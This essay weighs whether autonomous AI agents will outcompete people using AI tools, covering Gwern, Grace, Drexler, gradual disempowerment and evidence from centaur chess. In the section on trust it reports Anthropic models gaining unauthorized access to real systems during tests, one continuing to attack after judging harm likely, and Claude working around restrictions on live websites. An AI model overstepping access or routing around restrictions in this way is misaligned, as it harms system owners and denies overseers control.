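# Will autonomous AI agents outcompete humans who use AI tools?

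## Gwern's argument that agents beat tools

Writers on AI risk use the term *tool AI* for a system that returns information or suggestions and leaves every action to a person. An *agent AI*, or agent, is given an objective and then chooses and carries out the steps itself. A route planner that displays three ways to the airport is a tool, and a self-driving car that takes its passenger there is an agent. The distinction matters to people who worry about very capable machines, because tools seem to offer most of the benefit while leaving humans in charge. But if people who run agents outcompete people who consult tools, few will keep consulting tools for long, even if they would prefer to.

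There are at least three competitors, though much of the literature is written as if there were two. In a *human-tool team*, a person makes the decisions with the help of tool AI. A *supervised agent* does the work itself while a person sets the task, steers, or approves the result. An *unsupervised agent* goes from objective to finished result with nobody checking. Comparisons should probably include the supervised agent, since it gives up only some human control and gains much of an unsupervised agent's speed.

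The *competitive gap* is how much better, faster or cheaper an agent does a task than people using AI tools. A small gap may not matter much, just as a shop with slightly slower bookkeeping stays open. Agents win *decisively* only if the gap is so large that those who keep humans making the decisions lose markets, wars or influence.

### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set off the debate with a proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on May 11, 2012. The Singularity Institute was a small organization working on how to make superhuman AI safe. One of his complaints was that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent.

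Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He generalized this into two steps. First, a program computes which action would maximize some quantity, given the data it has. Then it either displays that action, with the likely consequences, or executes it. He thought nearly all software kept these steps separate, so a programmer could choose to have the program only display the action, and he expected the same of a general AI.

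Some people had already told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of rival teams. He answered that anyone who did this would be abandoning ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That may be a sound policy, but he did not deny that an agent might give its developers such an advantage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year. Most of his reply concerned safety. He argued that a program needs a model of the listener to explain a plan, and that optimizing what a person comes to believe can create its own risks. The true explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, is a search tree of billions of positions, which the user has to take on faith. In a passage on economics, Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. A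 computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because human advice in these cases would be too slow or expensive, or would add too little.

### The economic argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern turned that observation into a general argument that tools would lose to agents. He argues that agents have an economic advantage because they act without waiting for people, and that they also end up more intelligent.

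The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use to work out how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes to the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. In a ten-hour job where a person's decisions take one hour and machine work takes nine, p is 0.9. If the machine work becomes 100 times faster, it takes 5.4 minutes, and the whole job takes about 65 minutes, which is 9.2 times faster than before. Even if the machine work took no time, the person's hour would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

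An agent that also makes the decisions, at the same machine speed, has no such limit. The table also includes a supervised agent, assuming for illustration that its human overseer spends ten minutes setting the task and approving the result.

| Machine speed | Human-tool team | Supervised agent | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 114 min | 69 min | 60 min |
| 100 times faster | 65 min | 16 min | 6 min |
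| 1,000 times faster | 61 min | 11 min | 36 sec |

The human-tool team takes not quite twice as long as the unsupervised agent at a tenfold speed-up, and about a hundred times as long at a thousandfold. The strongest part of Gwern's economic case is that the gain from removing the person grows as the machines improve, until it is worth accepting a replacement that is worse in other respects but faster or cheaper. Supervision reduces the effect a great deal in the middle row and much less in the bottom one.

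The arithmetic treats the person's hour only as delay, but that hour may prevent a mistake that would waste more than an hour. It also compares how long one job takes, which matters only where finishing first brings an advantage. A drug company that analyzes its trial data in six minutes instead of sixty-five still needs years to run the trial on patients.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms compete to place orders fractions of a second ahead of each other. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, which he calls a crippling disadvantage. He applies the same reasoning to Knight Capital, a US trading firm that collapsed after its faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. He argues that no profitable firm could have had enough people checking its trades to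 catch such a fault in time. But Knight was fast and still lost its independence for lack of oversight, so a firm in that market has to avoid unchecked errors as well as slowness.

Besides speed, Gwern points to human error and loss of skill. He notes that human mistakes now cause the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and he doubts that having a pilot oversee an autopilot makes flying safer overall. He makes a similar point about human players spoiling chess engines' moves. The airline figure is weak evidence by itself because it leaves out the accidents that pilots averted. His argument about skill is stronger. People who follow a machine's advice for long enough lose the ability to check it, as drivers do with satellite navigation, and they then contribute little to the human-tool team while slowing it down.

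The military version of the argument combines several of these pressures. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operational pressure was turning the pilots it had into rubber stamps. He adds that by 2019, Pentagon papers had moved from promising a human decision toward weapons that people could only audit afterward. The recruiting problem is about labor, not reaction time, so more pilots or better pay would ease it. A race in which the faster weapon shoots first would be harder to fix, but he gives no figures for how often such races occur or how often a person still makes the decision to fire.

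In *From AGI to ASI*, a more recent Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a general selection process in which states and firms that adopt power-enhancing technology survive and expand while those that resist lose influence, regardless of how the technology affects human welfare. They think this rivalry might override regulation and public backlash, which could otherwise slow AI down. They do not examine weapons decisions, so the claim that speed is pushing people out of those decisions rests on the older reports that Gwern collected and this plausible theory of why it would happen.

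Gwern also argues that customers want agents. People who ask for a route want to be at their destination, and people who ask for a stock tip want the money, so advice is a substitute for what they are after. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with recent evidence: AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. This demand explains why companies build agents, but it doesn't show that a business will fail if it keeps people making its decisions. Gwern himself allows that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or stop adoption, and he concludes that buyers will prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse".

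### The intelligence argument

Gwern puts more weight on his other, less intuitive claim, that agents will be cleverer than tools as well as freer to act. He reasons that learning involves decisions, so a system that chooses which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more than one that doesn't make these choices.

Gwern's clearest mathematical example is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 1 has one of two labels, and the label switches at a single unknown place. A learner given labels at random points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the switch to within ε. A learner that chooses its points can request the label at the middle, discard the half without the switch, and repeat, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that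 means roughly ten labels instead of a thousand. Real problems have noisy labels and messier boundaries, so the savings won't always be this large, but nobody disputes that choosing examples can reduce the number of labels needed.

Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind first trained its networks to predict the moves in a collection of human games, and Gwern calls the system at that stage a tool AI. The program then played against itself and learned from winning and losing. Gwern says self-play took it from professional level to beyond any human, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in the human games.

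Both examples are good evidence that choosing helps learning, but much weaker evidence about human-tool teams, because most of the actions involved don't displace a person. In the labeling problem, a person could fetch the ten labels that the program requests. Karnofsky had foreseen that a tool could report which further data would help and why, and that its operators could relax their review as they came to trust it. Self-play happens inside a simulated game, before anyone uses the program, and the finished AlphaGo could display its preferred move to a human player as easily as play it. Gwern also counts as actions the attention mechanisms that let a neural network weight some parts of its input over others, and automated searches for better network designs. Developers can use all of these methods and still sell a product that only answers questions.

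So the argument supports only a narrower claim, that developers who let their learning algorithms choose will build better AI. That AI may then be used in a tool or in an agent. Gwern's argument still favors agents when the learning has to happen on the job. In his example of a robot arm, a dataset of random movements would contain almost no successful grips, so the system has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. If the interesting part of a job is like that, an agent gathers experience faster than a human-tool team because it doesn't have to wait for a human, and a small lead could grow.

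### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can decline to act and simply report its findings. Everything a tool can do is thus open to an agent, which has other options as well, and the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best choice from a smaller one contained in it:

max over agent's options of V ≥ max over tool's options of V

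where V is the value of the outcome. As a statement about the best achievable result this is correct. It compares the wrong things, however. Nobody competes by leaving a tool alone in a room. The rival to the AI agent is a tool together with a person, and a person is also an agent, who can act on the advice, reject it or go and find something out. The options of that pair are not a subset of the AI agent's options. The person may know what the client really meant, or hold the legal authority to sign. To show that the AI agent beats the pair one needs a further premise, that the person's contribution is worth less than the delay and error that come with it. That premise is a matter of fact, it varies from job to job, and no argument about sets will supply it.

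The proof also assumes an agent that already knows when not to act. Real agents have to learn this, and Gwern himself says that they need enough data to find out where acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. Where one wrong action is ruinous, the benefits may never outweigh the losses. The inequality is also useful only to the extent that V reflects what the owner wants. If the agent's objective differs from the owner's, extra options give the agent more ways to leave the owner worse off.

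A defender of Gwern can reply that the human using a tool often adds nothing. A driver who obeys every instruction from a navigation system does little more than steer for it, and Gwern notes that such drivers collectively change the traffic the system is trying to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which revives Karnofsky's idea as a "Scientist AI" trained explicitly to be non-agentic, accepts a version of this difficulty. Even an AI that only answers questions can count as an indirect agent, because its answers change the world through the people who act on them. Genewein and colleagues grant that superhuman ability does not in principle require agency, but they expect the pressure to cut slow and expensive human oversight to push systems toward autonomy. This reply is fair for teams in which the human no longer makes decisions, but it has little bearing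 on teams in which the human still does.

### Barak's reply, and what reinforcement learning has changed

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) made another objection to the intelligence argument in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*. GPT-style language models get most of their ability from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) across an enormous fixed body of text, without acting or waiting for rewards. Barak argued that pretraining could hardly work any other way, since nobody can run trillions of training steps if the system has to act in the world and wait for the result each time. Developers can build an agent on such a model, but in his view the agent is a thin layer on top of a non-agentic system that does 99.9 percent of the computation.

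Barak's reply does not challenge Gwern's economic argument. Barak accepted that agents are useful, and he neither defended human-tool teams nor claimed that people must stay in the loop. He concluded that if many agents can draw on the same underlying model, a world of many competing agents is more likely than a world with a single dominant one, though not necessarily safer.

His 99.9 percent figure described the models of early 2023. Since 2024, developers have put far more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training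 Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports the same shift at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post and so a weaker source, relays a disclosure by the coding company Cursor that its Composer 1.5 model used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model.

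The effect of the extra training on a model's abilities matters more than the training's share of the cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before, however much computation they used when answering. That looks a good deal like AlphaGo's step from imitation to self-play, and it favors Gwern. Barak's picture would hold up well if the extra training only drew out abilities that the pretrained model already had.

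Barak is still partly right. Reinforcement learning is no longer a thin layer on top, but it still depends on pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* stresses that reinforcement learning extracts much less information from its computation than pretraining does. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas a long attempt at a task in reinforcement learning may yield only a single score at the end. Without pretraining, a model would almost never succeed at a hard task, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. All the models named above began with pretraining.

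A model trained this way can answer questions in a chat window or, with access to a computer, carry out the work, so people still have Karnofsky's choice between displaying an action and executing it. But that choice has become easy to reverse. Developers now train models to complete tasks, and a company that keeps a person between display and execution can often remove that person without buying a different system.

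## Grace and Drexler: why people with tools might keep pace

Letting an AI act on its own, rather than advise a person who then acts, is worthwhile only if the AI does noticeably better than the person using it as a tool. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace doubted that the difference would be large. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, and her essay lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI would end in disaster.

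### A person with the latest tools

Grace thinks advanced AI should be compared with a person using the best tools of the day, whose abilities improve as the tools do. Discussions often compare it with an unaided human instead. For example, an agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image generators. If every new AI ability also comes as a tool, she thinks agents might still gain an overwhelming lead at important tasks, but it is unclear that they ever must.

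Grace argues that a smaller gap between agents and people with tools puts less pressure on people to hand over power, so any loss of control is slower and easier to counter. Subsidies for human involvement, or rules that put AI systems at an economic disadvantage, might then be enough to prevent it. She does not claim that people would win, so her argument could hold even if agents turned out to be somewhat better at everything.

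Grace grants agents three advantages. An equivalent tool may not exist, for instance if training a sufficiently capable system always produces an agent. An agent can also fit each step to the final goal, whereas a tool that does one part of a job lacks information about what the part is for. Finally, using a tool takes effort. Someone who can multiply large numbers in her head will do it more smoothly and more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

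She leaves open how much the missing tools and the knowledge of the goal matter. She argues that the effort of using a tool matters mostly for brief, unimportant tasks. Quick mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a big financial decision will fetch a calculator, and the delay is tiny compared with the time the decision takes. She therefore pictured a world in which agents excel at rapid interaction while tool AI does most one-off, important work, such as advanced science. However, agents have since begun doing advanced research.

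The calculator example works because a big financial decision needs the calculator only a few times. Suppose choosing a house takes 40 hours of thought and ten five-minute sessions with the calculator, which add about 2 percent. Then suppose a software project has 2,000 small steps, an AI needs ten seconds for each, and a person needs a minute to read each result and choose the next step. The AI working as an autonomous agent finishes in under six hours, while a person using it as a tool takes about 39. Both tasks are large and important, but the second requires far more exchanges between person and machine. The person can reduce the delay by handing over bigger pieces of work, but at some point the tool becomes a supervised agent.

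### Trust, and what a human check is worth

Grace expects distrust to hold agents back even where they perform somewhat better. An agent with slightly wrong aims does a slightly worse job, and even one with the right aims is a risk for its owner as long as nobody can verify those aims.

The value of a human check is easy to work out. If a check costs c and lowers the chance of a serious error from p to q, it pays whenever the error would cost more than

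L = c / (p − q)

In a hypothetical example, a $50 check that cuts the rate of serious errors from 10 percent to 4 percent pays for itself when an error costs more than about $833. If a better agent errs only 1 percent of the time, and the check cuts that to 0.4 percent, the threshold rises to about $8,333. As agents improve, checking is therefore worthwhile only at higher stakes. A firm with the better agent would stop reviewing work where a mistake costs $5,000 but keep reviewing work where it costs $50,000.

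Distrust lowers the threshold again. If the owner thinks the agent is equally likely to have an error rate of 10 percent or 1 percent, the check prevents an average of 3.3 errors per hundred jobs and is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $1,515. An excellent agent therefore gets nearly as much checking as a mediocre one until its owner has evidence of the difference. A long clean record would provide that evidence for ordinary mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. The firm also counts only its own losses, so if three quarters of the damage would fall on other people, the better agent's threshold rises fourfold, to about $33,000. Distrust is therefore a weak protection when outsiders would bear the harm.

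The distrust has some basis. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In its own assessment, Anthropic described a follow-up test in which it edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a higher chance of doing real harm but kept attacking. Anthropic also found that the models had stayed within the exercises, had not hidden evidence and had sometimes tried to stop. It thought such attacks unlikely in ordinary use.

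Anthropic's later report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. These actions are harder to attribute to one badly configured test. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is the sort of drawback Grace had in mind, and it affected a developer that knows its models better than any customer does.

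### Headroom

How far agents can pull ahead also depends on what Grace calls headroom, which is how much better a task could be done than it is now. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. She suggests that forks are already about 95 percent as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. Some tasks lack headroom because they are too hard. AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, for example. She sees more headroom where thinking time is the bottleneck, or where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. Overall, she guesses that there is a lot of headroom, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

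Grace's argument fits competitive tasks less well, because a bit more skill is always worth having when the goal is to beat an opponent. She points out that the gains may cancel, for example if superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defense lawyers and verdicts come out much as before. But they cancel only if both sides adopt the better system. Markets and wars are also contests, so limited headroom protects people least where Gwern expects competition to push them out.

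### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that very general ability could come from a large collection of AI services instead of an agent. In a LessWrong summary of the same title, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

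Translation is Drexler's main example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then stop. Developing a new service is also a bounded task. Some services would interpret what a client wants and suggest designs, and others would build, test and monitor the result. When no existing service can do a job, the development services make one that can. Together, the services can then do whatever an all-purpose agent could, which is why Drexler calls the model Comprehensive AI Services. AI would speed up AI research in the same way, without any system rewriting itself. Agents would be among the many products available to clients.

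People keep a role in this model without taking part in every step. Drexler separates participating in the work from guiding and monitoring it. Basic AI research could run at machine speed with people outside the loop, while applications that affect the world would have closer oversight. As Shah explains it, AI services would probably take over tactical decisions that need fast reactions, and people would keep the important strategic decisions, with AI advice. Drexler holds that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. This fits Grace's calculator example, since little is lost if a person spends a day on a strategic decision that takes a month.

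The critics mostly accepted that AI services would come first but doubted that they would stay competitive. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. Grace makes the same point about knowing the final goal, but Ngo thinks it matters a great deal. Shah agreed with Ngo, citing deep learning, where systems trained on a whole task at once have tended to beat systems engineers assembled from designed parts.

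Long projects raise a further problem, because something has to choose the services, combine them and keep track of the plan. Ngo thought that an overseer able to do this would need broad knowledge of the world and training on very long tasks, and would start to look like the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. The researcher Wei Dai made a similar objection in the discussion under Shah's summary. Drexler's model includes services that write long-term plans for people to read, but someone in a hurry could feed those plans straight to machines without requiring that people understand them.

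Ngo also doubted that people would keep making the strategic decisions. He argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice or on another AI's execution of it. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, argued that AI development had departed from the way Drexler expected services to be built. Barnett read the report as describing developers who train a separate model for each task. Instead, they now train one very large *foundation model* on general data and adapt it cheaply to each use. In his invented example, automating tasks separately costs $1 trillion per task. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later one costs only $1 billion. Automation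 then spreads quickly. It also depends on a few companies, and a flaw in one foundation model can spread to everything built on it.

This changes the economics more than it changes the case for bounded services. A company can still adapt a general model to translation alone, and Barnett expects many to do so because smaller, specialized models are cheaper to run. He makes an exception for jobs such as chief executive, where he thinks generality is worth paying for, and those jobs matter most for control. Cheap adaptation also weakens a barrier Drexler had counted on, because a model that can already do most things needs little more to become a general agent.

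By 2023 Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that language models suggested general agents were easier to build than he had thought, that somebody would probably develop them, and that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a unitary agent was worth more than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. More recently, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he again argued that people can steer very advanced AI through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. So the services model now describes an option people could choose, but it gives much less reason to expect that competition will lead to it.

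### Whether a slow loss of control is easier to stop

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, disagreed with Grace without trying to measure the gap between agents and people with tools. They argued that developers will keep building more capable systems until some can disempower humanity, so a comparison at any one moment matters little. They also replied that the danger requires only some valuable tasks with a lot of headroom, and that taking over the world is probably one of them.

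When an AI only proposes plans and people carry them out, Jenner and Treutlein treat the people and the AI together as one goal-directed system, to which their argument still applies. If the objective is too hard for humanity to achieve now, a plan that works will have to use methods nobody has thought of, and the people may be unable to tell whether it has terrible side effects. Such a team could keep pace with any agent without its people being in control. Grace's argument depends on people understanding the advice well enough to refuse it.

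Grace also assumes that a slow loss of control leaves time to act. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) dispute how useful that time would be. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Workers earn about 60 percent of US output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it, so companies have to attend to what people want. States need willing taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work better, companies and states can get by with less human participation, and those that keep relying on people lose ground, even if no AI seizes power.

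A simple calculation shows how the two views fit together. Suppose human-run and agent-run firms begin with equal shares of a market, and the human-run firms grow 3 percent a year while the agent-run firms grow 5 percent. After 50 years the human-run firms still have about 28 percent. If the agent-run firms grow 30 percent a year instead, the human-run share falls to 9 percent in ten years. Grace is right that the size of the gap matters a lot, because it determines whether people have decades to respond or only a few years. But if nobody corrects it, even a small gap will eventually leave human-run firms with very little of the market.

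Grace's remedies are subsidies for human work and rules that hold AI back, and both depend on a government that still answers to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this accountability erodes. A state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less, much as governments funded by oil revenue do today. Using those taxes to support displaced workers can make this worse, because citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their profits lobbying against the rules.

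Elsewhere in her essay, Grace answers that AI systems will probably not receive wages, so the proceeds of their work would go to human owners, and the systems would not accumulate power just by being productive. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in what they call *relative disempowerment*, where people stay rich through ownership or redistribution but make a shrinking share of the decisions. That could be catastrophic or comfortable, depending on whether the owners can still change course, which legal ownership doesn't guarantee.

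*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. That criticism is fair against the extreme version, in which machines replace people in nearly everything, but weaker against the milder one, because the agent-run firms in the calculation above never increase their advantage. A weaker part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that they take for granted that machines will be more competitive in almost every social role. If people with tools nearly keep pace, they continue to earn wages and pay taxes, and they keep much of their leverage while governments decide what to do. On either view, early action seems much more promising than late action.

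### Resisting the pressure by design or by law

Some of the people most worried about agents accept that competition favors agents and want to change the terms of that competition. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argue that rivalry between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous AI. They propose a non-agentic system, Scientist AI, that would explain data and estimate probabilities. They want scientists to use it for research, including research on how to build more advanced AI safely. They also want it to act as a guardrail on other people's agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that chance is above a set limit.

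If human scientists who use Scientist AI as a research tool fall too far behind laboratories run by agents, some will give it up. The guardrail is easier to keep in use, because it lets agents compete and works at machine speed. If an automatic check cost 50 cents and caught as many errors as the $50 human one, it would save money with the better agent wherever a mistake cost more than about $83. Many firms would install such a guardrail in their own interest. But a reckless competitor could still save the computing cost and avoid false alarms by going without it, and would gain most where the harm fell on others.

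The design is also easy to undo. Bengio and his co-authors warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. They conclude that only global coordination can end the race, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree once they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general all at once. According to the essay's summary, if the AI race continues, AI itself will win, as a faster, smarter and cheaper alternative to people. Aguirre therefore wants governments to set limits by law, as they have for nuclear weapons and the bioengineering of humans. He would still have companies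 build many other forms of AI, as long as these systems remain human tools.

This plan requires the most restraint from competitors, since every government and company able to build such an agent has to hold back, including whichever is in the lead. In a later essay, which his campaign's website promotes, Aguirre argues that holding back is in their own interest because a superintelligent agent would absorb its builders' power instead of adding to it. Leaders who believed this would not think they were giving up power they could have kept, but those who thought they could control the agent would see holding back as giving up a large advantage, and would want proof that their rivals were doing the same. Inspectors would have to watch how people run the permitted models as well as which models they build, because a simple loop can turn an advisory system into an agent.

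## Chess: how long human-engine teams stayed ahead

Chess players were making the comparison Grace calls for long before she wrote about it. The same chess program, or *engine*, can play alone or advise a person, so anyone can check whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone.

### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½, 15 months after losing to him 4–2. Kasparov responded by proposing "advanced chess", in which each player can consult a computer. Players later called a person paired with an engine a *centaur*.

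Kasparov played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5. They tied 3–3. At this stage the person chose the moves. A player would form a plan, then use the engine to check the moves he was considering for blunders. If the engine rated several moves as equal, he relied on his own judgment. Since both players had engines, the match couldn't show whether a centaur was better than an engine alone.

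Freestyle tournaments came closer to settling that, because they let people and computers enter in any combination. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, which is ordinary for club players, while grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more. Two specialized Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, didn't reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

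The person now chose moves mostly from the engines' suggestions. A team could run several engines on the same position, see where they disagreed and decide which line to analyze further. Skill with engines mattered more than skill at chess. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, won two of the eight events. A Danish mathematician with a rating of 2163 reached the final of another, beating a grandmaster on the way, with a computer he considered below average. However, an entry built on Hydra won the second event, so the amateurs' victory in the first is weak evidence that human-engine teams were generally better than the best machines.

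### Regan's comparison with engines alone

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made a much larger comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He collected 850 performances from the freestyle events and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, each with at least 100 moves. Half of the engine performances came from international computer tournaments and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. Regan judged the moves with a newer engine, Stockfish 4, and ranked all the performances together.

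One of his measures was how often a player chose Stockfish's preferred move. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places, where two equally good groups would have taken about 50 each. They did slightly worse than the engines on another measure, average error, which is how much worse the chosen move was than the best one in Stockfish's evaluation.

The two measures can disagree because move-matching doesn't account for the size of a mistake. Suppose a team plays Stockfish's move 75 times out of 100 and gives away a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 25 moves, for a total of 2.5 pawns. An engine that matches Stockfish only 65 times, but gives away a twentieth of a pawn on each of the other 35 moves, gives away 1.75 pawns in total. The team therefore ranks higher on move-matching even though it gives away more.

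Regan traces the disagreement in his data to the CEGT engines, which had much lower average errors than the engines in the other computer events. They also had more time, with three hours per side for a 60-move game, compared with between 75 minutes and two hours under the freestyle limits. Regan doesn't separate out the effect of the extra time, but it probably made the engines look stronger than they would have with less. Apart from that, average error is the better guide to strength, since a player loses nothing by choosing a different move that is just as good.

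Another limitation is that Stockfish, the engine used to evaluate the moves, rarely spent more than 20 seconds on each, less than the players did, so it may have marked some very deep moves as errors. Regan replies that a quick check can still pick up the overall quality of play. He had also dealt with a bias in his 2010 version of the study, which used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves although many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. A remaining problem is that some freestyle entries, such as Hydra, were mostly or entirely machine.

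Even so, the results don't fit Gwern's view that people spoiled their engines' moves, at least for 2005 to 2008. The old freestyle teams still dominated on move-matching when Regan added engine performances from the next five years, so the people do not seem to have done much harm.

### How the advantage faded

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs (human-engine teams) over engines alone. Kasparov disagreed, and as late as 2017 he was confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best computers. But that year an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. A single tournament result could be a fluke, but this one fits Cowen's assessment.

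Correspondence chess, in which players may use engines freely and spend days or weeks on a move, has continued for longer. Before engines were useful, the best players won most of their games. Hans Berliner took the world title in 1968 with 12 more wins than losses. The winner of the 2009–2011 championship won six games, according to *World Championship 24 Final* from the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). The winner of the 2015–2018 championship won only three, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

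| World final | Champion's wins | Champion's draws |
|---|---|---|
| 24th (2009–2011) | 6 | 10 |
| 29th (2015–2018) | 3 | 13 |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 2 | 14 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 1 each, for ten joint champions | 15 each |

Jon Edwards, the American who became champion in the 32nd final, won two games, but even these overstate his ability to beat his opponents. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one opponent blundered through what must have been a clerical error in entering a move, and another seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards tied on points with three others and took the title on a tie-break, by 68.25 to 68.

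The Spectator counts only one ordinary decisive game among the 120 that didn't involve the forfeiting player. The tournament table, reprinted in Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, shows four decisive results among those games. One of the four came from the clerical error, so better play decided at most three of the 120 games.

The federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins in the next final. All ten wins came after the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten opponents whose games against him were unfinished became joint champions. The other six players had already drawn with him and missed a share of the title by half a point. By August 2026, 54 percent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws, according to a later commissioner's report (Tani, 2026).

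### What the draws can't show

Every player in a correspondence final has an engine, so these draws are between human-engine teams. They don't show how a team would do against an unsupervised engine, so they don't establish that the human has become useless.

These draws would be a poor test even if one of the players were an unattended engine. Suppose a human-engine team beat such an engine in 2 percent of games and drew the rest. Over the 16 games of a final, the team would still have a 72 percent chance of winning none. When both sides play almost perfectly, there is little of what Grace calls headroom, so neither a person nor a better engine can add much. The draws could therefore also hide a small advantage for engines alone.

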